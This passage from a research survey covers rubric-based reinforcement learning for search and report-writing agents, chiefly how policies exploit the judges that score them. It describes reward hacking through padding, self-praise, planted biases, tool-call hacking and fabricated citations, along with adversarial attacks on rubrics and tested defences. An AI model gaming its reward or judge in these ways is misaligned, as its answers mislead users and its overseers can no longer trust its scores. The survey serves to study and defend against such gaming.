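The trained rubrics improved the agent more than their agreement with experts would suggest. Moving from a general rubric to GPT-5's rubrics raised agreement with the experts by 12 points but the agent's score by only 0.5. Moving from GPT-5's rubrics to the trained writer's raised agreement by another 5 points and the agent's score by 5.9. Perhaps only the trained rubrics captured the qualities that matter to the benchmark, but each rubric source had only one training run, so the pattern may not be repeatable. The trained rubrics also helped in a simpler search-then-write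 setup, where they raised Tongyi DeepResearch from 40.5 to 45.2 and the general-purpose Qwen3-30B from 35.0 to 41.0.

### Scoring each stage of the work

Most step rewards for search depend on a known answer. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, put a judge in its place.

Their agent works in four marked stages: plan, research, review and answer. It learned this format by imitating Gemini 3.1 Pro. During reinforcement learning, Gemini 3 Flash compares attempts at the same question, writes criteria for each stage and scores every stage. The credit for a stage is its own score plus a weighted share of the scores that follow:

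$$G_k = R_k + \sum_{j>k} \lambda_{k,j} R_j$$

Suppose the four stages score 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, and each stage's reward is its own score plus half the sum of the later stages' scores. The plan, as the first stage, gets 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 1.4, and the answer, as the last, gets only its own 0.8. GRPO then compares plans with other plans and answers with other answers.

The judge reads the whole attempt, so it might mark a plan highly just because the final answer turned out well. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues tested this by hiding the answers of 265 attempts and rescoring the earlier stages. The marks were identical in 89.9% of cases. This rules out a strong influence of the answer on the earlier marks, though consistent marks can still be wrong.

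The same model also learns to write short lessons from its past attempts. A judge scores each lesson for how much it should help next time, and the best ones go into a store that the agent consults during training. The main test scores are for the agent without the store.

On HealthBench, ResearchQA, DeepResearch Bench and *ResearchRubrics*, the agent averaged 49.2 after imitation and 55.5 after 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning. DR Tulu averaged 53.6 at 1,900 steps, and OpenAI's product averaged 59.9. These averages aren't comparable to DR Tulu's 65.6 because they leave out ScholarQA, the benchmark where DR Tulu scores highest, and include a harder one.

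In these figures, RubricEM finished ahead of DR Tulu because it had a higher score before reinforcement learning, not because its reinforcement learning worked better. On the same four benchmarks, DR Tulu rose by 7.6 points during reinforcement learning, from 46.0, and RubricEM rose by 6.3. RubricEM's search tool, which uses a Gemini model, probably helped. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 24.5 on HealthBench with that tool and 5.9 with DR Tulu's tools.

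The evidence for stage rewards is a separate experiment in which four versions started from the same model, used the same search tool and trained for 600 steps. One copied DR Tulu's evolving rubrics for the final answer. Adding either stage scores or lessons improved the average, and adding both improved it most. The test is fair, but each version answered only 100 questions per benchmark. When Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice on HealthBench, its score on a single question changed by 17 points on average. With 100 questions, chance alone could move a benchmark score by about two points.

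### Training the writer and the evaluator together

An evaluator that never changes may stop being useful once the policy satisfies it. DR Tulu addresses this by adding criteria, while *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains the evaluator as well. Its method, SCORE, uses one model as both evaluator and writer. As evaluator, the model chooses a few dimensions, such as coverage of the evidence or handling of contradictions, and weights them. As writer, it sees those choices and produces several reports. It then acts as evaluator again, searching for its own evidence and scoring the reports.

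The reward for a report is

$$R = a \left(1 + \sum_j w_j s_j\right)$$

where *a* measures whether the report is valid or accurate, and *s* is its score on dimension *j*. Multiplying by *a* means that an invalid report earns nothing, however well it scores on the chosen dimensions. In DR Tulu's formula, by contrast, good marks elsewhere can make up for a serious error.

The evaluator also receives a reward, which is higher when several reports written under the same rubric reach the same conclusions. Zhu, Cai and colleagues treat this agreement as a signal of stability rather than a test of correctness. A rubric can produce agreement by leading every report to the same mistake or by avoiding disputed questions. The method has some protection against this, because a fixed outside program limits which dimensions the evaluator can choose, a filter discards invalid rewards, and a penalty keeps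 the model close to its starting point.

Zhu, Cai and colleagues justify using one model to both write and judge reports by showing that models that write better reports also judge them better. This correlation across models is weak support, since larger models tend to be better at everything. The paper reports consistent improvements on deep-research benchmarks. Its judge changes with the policy during training, whereas DR Tulu's test used Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, as a fixed judge.

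*EvoLM* (2026) keeps more of the evaluator fixed. One model writes the rubric, a second answers the question, and a frozen judge applies the rubric. Training alternates between the first two models. The rubric writer earns reward when its rubric correctly ranks pairs of the second model's answers, much as Lv and colleagues' writer does with the experts' pairs. Its reward is therefore based on judgements about quality instead of agreement among reports, so the value of the method depends on where the rankings come from.

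### Who graded the tests

The table lists the measured gains from reinforcement learning. DR Tulu's averages on other projects' benchmarks show how much the figures depend on the choice of tests.

| Agent | Source of the rubrics | Benchmarks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, final | Web search, then comparison of attempts | ScholarQA, HealthBench, ResearchQA, DeepResearch Bench | 53.9 | 65.6 |
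| DeepRubric | Evidence trees | ScholarQA, ResearchQA, DeepResearch Bench | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| DR Tulu, final | As above | The same three | 59.9 | 69.8 |
| RubricEM | Comparison of attempts at each stage | HealthBench, ResearchQA, DeepResearch Bench, *ResearchRubrics* | 49.2 | 55.5 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | As above | The same four | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, trained by Lv and colleagues | Writer trained on expert preferences | DeepResearch Bench | 41.8 | 49.3 |

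Models graded all four benchmarks, and two of the graders were also used in training DR Tulu. GPT-4.1-mini, which graded ResearchQA, had also been the training judge, so the 7.2-point gain there is the weakest evidence of the four. GPT-4.1, which graded HealthBench, had written the training rubrics. Gemini models graded ScholarQA and DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu gained 16.0 and 6.4 points, so its improvement can't come only from learning to write what GPT models score highly, though Gemini models may share some of the GPT models' errors.

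The graders are repeatable. When GPT-4.1 scored the same HealthBench answers twice, the average scores were 37.67 and 37.51. It is less certain that the graders agree with people. In Lv and colleagues' data, GPT-5 picked the report that most experts preferred only about 60% of the time. The paired reports were deliberately close in quality, so this figure understates how well a model separates a good report from a bad one. But a gain of one or two points on a model-graded benchmark also reflects a small difference, and readers might not notice it or might prefer the other report.

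The closest thing to an expert test of DR Tulu is a set of 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, such as how a particular mutation in a calcium channel gene causes disease. Shao and colleagues built it from findings that medical geneticists had published when deciding which patients might benefit from a type of gene therapy, and two specialists agreed on each answer. The agent had no training on this task and could not retrieve the paper containing the answers. It recovered more of the experts' facts than untrained Qwen3-8B with the same search tools, but fewer than the systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It was competitive with those systems on how well its sources supported its claims. The experts supplied the reference answers, but GPT-4.1 again graded the responses.

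## How do agents learn to exploit the judges that score them?

A model in training can raise its score in two ways without writing better answers. The judge may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet. Or the judge may apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important, so an answer can gain points as it gets worse. Better judges make far fewer mistakes of the first kind, but they can't deduct points for faults the rubric doesn't mention.

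The two most detailed studies of this problem trained models to answer questions or follow instructions, not to search. Evidence from agents that search or write reports is thinner. It suggests the same thing, but most of it comes from a single training run or from a trend with more than one possible explanation.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO and question-specific rubrics to train four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each subject, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored one copy's answers, and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the other's. The strong judge less often credits an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet.

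The reward did not include scores from the panel of three frontier models. Every 25 steps, the panel scored each policy's answers to 300 test questions using the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's came from differences between the judges.

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward rose until the end of the run. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, so the later gains appeared only in GPT-4o-mini's scores. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together.

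The two medical policies diverged in the same way on HealthBench, which has physician-written rubrics and was not used in training. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

### The exploitation rate

To measure how much of this learning was false, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel models reject:

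$$E = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion, and *J* is 1 if every panel model marks it unmet. If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% under the weak judge in medicine and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

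Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a strong judge reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. The steady rates under the strong judge are weak evidence that exploitation remains, because any judge makes some mistakes. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% of all criteria, and the panel found that those answers met only about a quarter of the rubric. By a rough calculation, 15% of this judge's credits were already wrong before training. A policy that had learned nothing about the judge would produce a similar rate.

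The rise under the weak judge is better evidence. Part of it could come from the policy running out of real improvements, which would make mistakes a larger share of the new credits. But random mistakes wouldn't make the training reward keep rising while the panel's score and the HealthBench score fell.

### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 credits that the panel rejected, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. One of the medical criteria shows how they differ. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge could wrongly credit each of these hypothetical answers:

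- The answer says that plasma rises more than red cell mass but doesn't mention dilution. The judge accepts part of a criterion as the whole. This type made up 36.0% of the cases.
- The answer says that blood becomes more dilute during pregnancy, and the judge infers the comparison between plasma and red cells. In 34.6% of cases, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it.
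- The answer says that blood volume changes during pregnancy, and the judge accepts it because the topic is right. Loose matching of this kind made up the remaining 29.4%.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of the three types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. Clearer instructions may not help much, since the grading prompt already told every judge to reject a multi-part criterion unless the answer met every part. All three types of mistake favour answers that touch on many points over answers that make a few points precisely.

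### A signal for when to stop

Checking a policy against three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each test question. They then compute how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

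$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

The average is per token. If a typical token has probability 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves toward zero.

In all four runs the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's score peaked. The training reward did not indicate the peak. In the three medical runs with the weak judge, one per policy size, stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping where the training reward was highest lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. These losses are small because the panel's score falls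 slowly after its peak.

The gap measures progress toward answers written with the rubric in view, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits. In the same test, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without seeing it. The untrained model could already write most of what the criteria required, so much of what rubric training teaches may be how to guess the criteria.

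### When the rubric leaves something out

To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

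| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics give 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. A rubric can list the facts an answer should mention, but it can't list every way the answer could mislead. During training, the policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Criteria for safety disclaimers improved the most, from 25.6% satisfied to 60.4%.

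When the policy's answers to the same question met more of the criteria that reward content, they also contained more claims and more false ones. The proportion of false claims stayed about the same, so longer answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

The panel's preference for the untrained model probably overstates the damage. When judging without a rubric, the panel was instructed to count false claims, rate conciseness, and score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. These instructions are sensible, but they favour the shorter of two answers. On HealthBench questions, the policy's overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

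### Missing criteria or a bad sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal but attributes it to a different part of the method. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after training on medical rubrics. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. Those criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient. The trained model's answers were four times as long as before. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, it produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria that applied, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

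The paper attributes this to the weighted sum that turns marks into a reward, which lets easy points make up for missing the critical decision. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Swapping good advice for a medical term would therefore have increased the reward.

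They then left every criterion's wording unchanged but gave credit only when a whole group of related criteria held. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, whereas shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. Summing the criteria is therefore part of the cause, but not all of it, because about two thirds of the loss remained and some faults weren't covered by any criterion. For example, adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer did not lower its score under the original rubrics.

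The reversal doesn't occur in every domain. Two judges that compared answers without a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but in creative and practical writing they preferred the trained one almost every time. In science they disagreed: one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. Judges without a rubric have their own biases, so their verdicts are imperfect evidence of quality.

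Exploiting an incomplete rubric can make text shorter or longer, depending on which raises the particular reward more easily. In *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a model that generates scientific abstracts scored 8 out of 8 with a single short sentence that mentioned the right organism, data type, sample size and other details. Each check was correct, but none required the text to be a proper abstract. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a policy learned to fill biographies with exact dates, institutions and award years, many of them wrong, because each one counted as another checkable claim. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

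### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, researchers don't know which biases a judge has, so they can't say exactly when a policy began to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced CHERRL, a testbed that plants a known bias in the reward:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J + \alpha b$$

*J* is the ordinary judge's score. A second judge looks only for one planted feature and sets *b* to 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. When *b* is 1, the answer gets a bonus α, which is 0.5 in the main experiments. If the feature is a closing claim that the answer fully meets the user's needs, an answer that deserves 0.6 scores 1.1 with the claim, more than an answer that deserves 0.9 and doesn't include it. The program records *J* separately, so researchers can see the total score diverge from it.

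The team planted four biases, one at a time, in two sets of tasks, health questions from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct. The biases favoured certain words, a fixed three-part format, a warm closing tone, and self-praise. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The team counted exploitation as starting once the bonus had made the two scores clearly differ and the favoured feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. Both conditions depend on a cut-off, so the team tried 12 combinations of cut-offs and used the most frequent result.

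The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two, it never found the bias, probably because the rewarded feature was rare in answers to those tasks.

| Planted bias | Tasks | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Words ("feel free") | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Words ("empower") | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
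| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. If 10% of poor answers contain self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 means about 5.6% of good answers do.

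Within each set of tasks, the policy found the bias with the highest ratio first and the one with the lowest ratio last. GRPO would produce this order because it reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. If good answers often end with a friendly closing, reinforcing them makes the closing more common, and the policy gets the bonus more often. Self-praise appears mostly in poor answers, whose low quality cancels part of the bonus, so it stays rare for longer.

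The pattern rests on six runs, and the ratios are noisy. Repeating the "feel free" experiment with other bonus sizes gave ratios from 0.79 to 0.91. None of the ratios is far above 1, so the early biases were not strongly linked to good answers. A more accurate reading is that a policy is slow to find a bias that goes with bad answers.

The policy discovers a bias sooner when the bonus is larger, but a smaller bonus doesn't prevent discovery. It found the "feel free" bias at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. After finding a bias, it usually spread the feature through its answers within about 100 steps. The format bias spread more slowly, apparently because the format was hard to produce. When asked to use the format, the untrained model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

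### What the exploits cost

On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training with an unbiased judge raised this to 47.4. The policy that learned to say "feel free" scored 44.4 and the one that learned warm closings scored 43.2, so both improved on the untrained model but lost most of the gain from training. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, well below the untrained model. Self-praise also hurt instruction following, lowering the score on a strict test from 31.7 before training to 23.7.

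Self-praise was the most harmful bias and the slowest to appear. A developer's trial run of 300 steps would have shown no sign of it on either set of tasks.

General tests can also miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to everyday requests, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5. The team suspects that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features.

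Self-praise also arises when researchers don't deliberately introduce it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a judge that gave high scores to answers merely for claiming to be correct. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight attempts at a question received full rubric marks in 41.2% of cases. The rubric provides no learning signal for GRPO in those groups, so an exploit can stop useful learning as well as reward bad answers.

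### Finding the onset from training logs

Developers who train on real rubrics have no separate unbiased score to watch. CHERRL therefore introduces a detection agent that sees only what such developers would have: each step's questions, answers, rubrics and training scores. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy has started doing, measures how often that behavior appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began to increase sharply. In one run, it noticed the "feel free" closings without being told what to look for and correctly traced their onset to step 91.

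Over the six runs where exploitation occurred, the detection agent's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by 198 steps using the same Qwen model, and by 269 and 274 using two of Anthropic's models. Two simpler monitors, which read samples from fixed steps and judged each step separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Giving them the scores as well did not improve their average performance. This kind of exploitation is easier to see as a change over time than in any single answer, which may look fluent.

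The agent cost about $0.05 per run, against about $1.50 for Claude Code with Anthropic's larger models. But all six test runs contained exploitation, so the results can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. Each run also had only one bias, which left visible traces in the wording or layout. Even then, the agent sometimes got the date right but the cause wrong, as when it described the warm-closing bias as padding.

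### Cases in search and report agents

An agent that searches has more ways to exploit its reward than a model that only answers, because the reward may also cover its queries, its use of sources and its citations. The clearest published example is in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training small models.

Verma's search agent earned points for a correct answer and for grounding, measured by how many of the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages. It lost points for making many tool calls, repeating queries and formatting calls badly. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen to 19.9%, from 26.8% at step 500. The agent was making only about one search per question. Even without answering correctly, it could earn grounding points by reusing the words of whatever page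 it found and avoid penalties by searching less.

A formula computed this reward from the text, without a judge. Any reward that adds points for good behaviour to points for correct answers has the same weakness. However, Verma's case is one run with one model. The agent's training later collapsed completely, but that is weaker evidence of exploitation because agents rewarded only for correct answers have also collapsed.

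*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) describes another exploit, tool-call hacking. The agent makes properly formatted searches and gives correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the searches return. A simple test is to change the search results and see whether the answer changes. Agents can learn this whenever they can answer from memory, as they did on many of the training questions whose answers Wikipedia couldn't support.

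Ma and colleagues point to a second symptom, agents that settle on one tool. During training, the open agent DeepResearcher concentrated its calls on fewer and fewer of its tools. This is harder to interpret, since an agent that has learned which tool works best would do the same.

Padding in long reports is also hard to tell apart from improvement. In *O-Researcher* (2026), a team at the electronics company OPPO trained a report-writing agent with GRPO. Its reports grew steadily longer, which the team took as a sign of more detail. A judge supplied 60% of the reward by scoring four qualities, which included completeness but not conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy learned to write at length under these conditions, although O-Researcher's reports may well have improved too.

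The OPPO team also saw the agent search more and open more pages, which they interpreted as deeper evidence gathering. But a fifth of the reward depended directly on the number of tool calls. The program scored the smaller of two counts, searches and pages opened, giving no credit for two, half credit for five and full credit for eight. The agent could therefore raise its score by opening more pages, whether or not it used them. A penalty for exceeding eight limited this.

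Copying is a known risk for agents with a citation reward, and DR Tulu's training added criteria against it. There is less direct evidence of citation stuffing, where a report piles up sources to look well supported, but several teams expect it and have designed rewards to prevent it. In *AgentCPM-Report* (2026), the reward checks whether each paragraph has a reasonable length and number of citations, and a single invented citation reduces the score for citation precision to zero. Zhu, Wei and colleagues have a judge check whether each source supports its claim, and also penalise uncited factual statements.

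The closest measurement comes from general-purpose language models. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked 12 open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in base models, trained only to predict text, and 56.7% in versions with further training. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the further-trained versions but not in the base models. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of the citations, without telling it which were real. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

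A judge that counts sources without opening them would reward fabricated ones. Naboulsi acknowledges that such a reward has not been shown to cause fabrication, since models that have learned to follow instructions may invent sources simply because the user asked for some. An experiment could settle the question by training copies of one agent with different citation rewards and counting the false citations in their reports.

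## Which defences against judge exploitation have been tested?

Researchers have tested repairing a rubric before training, ignoring some of its criteria at each training step, predicting which loopholes a policy will find, and watching for exploits during training and acting on them. Each defence delayed or reduced exploitation in at least one test, usually modestly. The most trustworthy measurements come from mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. On open-ended questions, the evidence that a defence worked is usually another language model's judgement. None of these tests trained an agent to write long cited reports.

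### How easily an attacker can beat a rubric

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One question required a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials, so the honest answer is that they support no such figure. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a probability of zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

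In each test, a model first writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes the answer it expects to score highest. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores that answer and an honest one. Opus 5 then checks the attacking answer against a certificate, which lists the claims that the evidence does and does not allow. The attack succeeds if that answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest one.

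Across 150 questions, attacks beat 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 questions that Qin and colleagues selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, attacks beat 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of the 45 questions, and seven of the eleven models wrote question-specific rubrics that failed more often. Qin and colleagues suspect that a specific criterion, such as "state the threshold", shows the attacker which false claim to make.

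Prompting models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence helps somewhat. The failure rate on the 45 questions fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the fall for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it would not be after correcting for three comparisons. Rubrics that restated the certificates never failed, but the certificates were also used to decide whether an attack counted, so this result mostly follows from the design.

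These rates describe a deliberate attacker, and a policy in training isn't one. Qin and colleagues also sampled five answers to each of 18 questions from a model that never saw the rubric. On 13 questions, at least one answer was honest, and the rubric never ranked a dishonest answer first. On the other five questions, every answer was dishonest, so no rubric could have picked an honest one. Reinforcement learning searches much harder than a choice among five answers, and this experiment doesn't show where it would fall between that choice and a deliberate attacker.

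The rates also depend heavily on which model checks the answers. With the same 45 rubrics and attacks, the success rate was 33% when Opus 5 checked, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. All three read the same certificates, so a mistake in a certificate could affect all three results.

### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses attacks of this kind to improve rubrics. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task, and a quality judge confirms that the fault matters. Another step then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. The revised rubric deducts marks for the error about Asia. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after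 three without an accepted revision.

In pairs where one answer was known to be better, the repaired rubrics identified it 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The figure fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described likely faults instead of writing a complete bad answer.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 everyday requests, and their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Their rubrics raised the 7B model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 28.9% to 33.6%, while the best competing rubrics raised it to 32.4%.

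GPT-4.1, the judge in these tests, was not very independent of the training judge, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. HealthBench's hard questions are a somewhat better check, since physicians wrote the criteria. The same model's score on them rose from 28.9 to 32.2, against 30.8 for the best competitor, but GPT-4.1 again graded the answers. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the training judge gave false credit, and they call their evidence of reduced hacking "indirect".

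The extra model calls for each rubric are needed only once, before training. A more serious limit is that the same model attacks the rubric, confirms the faults and repairs them. A fault will remain if the model fails to recognise it at any of these steps, and if the model wrongly confirms a fault, the revised rubric may penalise good answers.

### Removing criteria at random

Evolving rubrics change the criteria as the policy changes. *Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric fixed but ignores a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step. All attempts at a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing at steps where that criterion is ignored.

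Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 points and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion is independently removed with a 50% chance, both answers still lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, so its standard deviation is 2, while the second's is 1. Training gets a steadier signal from the second answer. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

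GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to questions outside the training data. The table shows the scores Claude gave without dropout and with 50% dropout.

| Policy and subject | Peak, without | Peak, with | Steps 400–600, without | Steps 400–600, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
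| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. In science, stopping the plain 8B run at its peak would have given a model about 10 points better than the average dropout model from steps 400 to 600. Stopping at the right time therefore helps more than dropout, which is why easily computed signals of when to stop, such as the self-internalization gap, are useful.

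The gain in medicine may not be real. The researchers repeated only one setting, the 4B medical policy, and its two dropout runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 8B science policy's 7-point gain is larger than the difference between those two runs, and its advantage lasted through two full passes over the data. Exploitation remained common even with the science policy. GPT-4o-mini gave credit where Claude did not on 29.5% of criteria, down from 37.3% without dropout.

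The method needs no extra judging and hardly changes the training reward, but removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower medical score than removing none. A variant removes near-duplicate criteria together. If three criteria restate one requirement, removing each independently with 50% probability drops all three one time in eight, while removing them as a block drops all three half the time. Block removal scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent removal across six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain was in the 4B medical setting and was measured against the weaker of the two runs with independent removal.

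Rubric dropout can't help with a fault that no criterion covers, because every subset of the rubric also omits it. Claude graded with the same benchmark rubrics as GPT-4o-mini, so its scores would not show such a fault either.

### Predicting which loophole comes first

A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces the exploit and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates to estimate a pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded exploits per training step:

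$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

A pattern's exposure is *N* × *p* × *a*, where *N* is the number of responses per step, *p* is the share that show the pattern, and *a* is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 61% of the time has an exposure of about 6.2. A pattern that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The policy should therefore find the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

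Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics with a 1.5B policy and 14 known tricks, such as answering only "Thought process:". The untrained policy almost never used the tricks (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the team added them to its imitation data. The policy began exploiting the judge in 12 of 36 main runs, and each time it first used the trick with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted that first trick in six runs, and the policy's own habits alone did so in two.

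This evidence is unusually clean because a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, measured whether answers were actually correct. The checker agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The judges accepted about a fifth of responses to these problems early in training, so a response that fooled them scored well above its group's average and got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 under GRPO. On easy problems, where most responses passed, an accepted response got an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8.

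Knowing the likely exploit doesn't make it easy to prevent. The team repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. In two of them, blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often didn't change the first exploit. When the rule blocked the original first exploit, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later, with a different pattern. A prediction is therefore probably more useful for rejecting a judge before training than for fixing its flaws one at a time.

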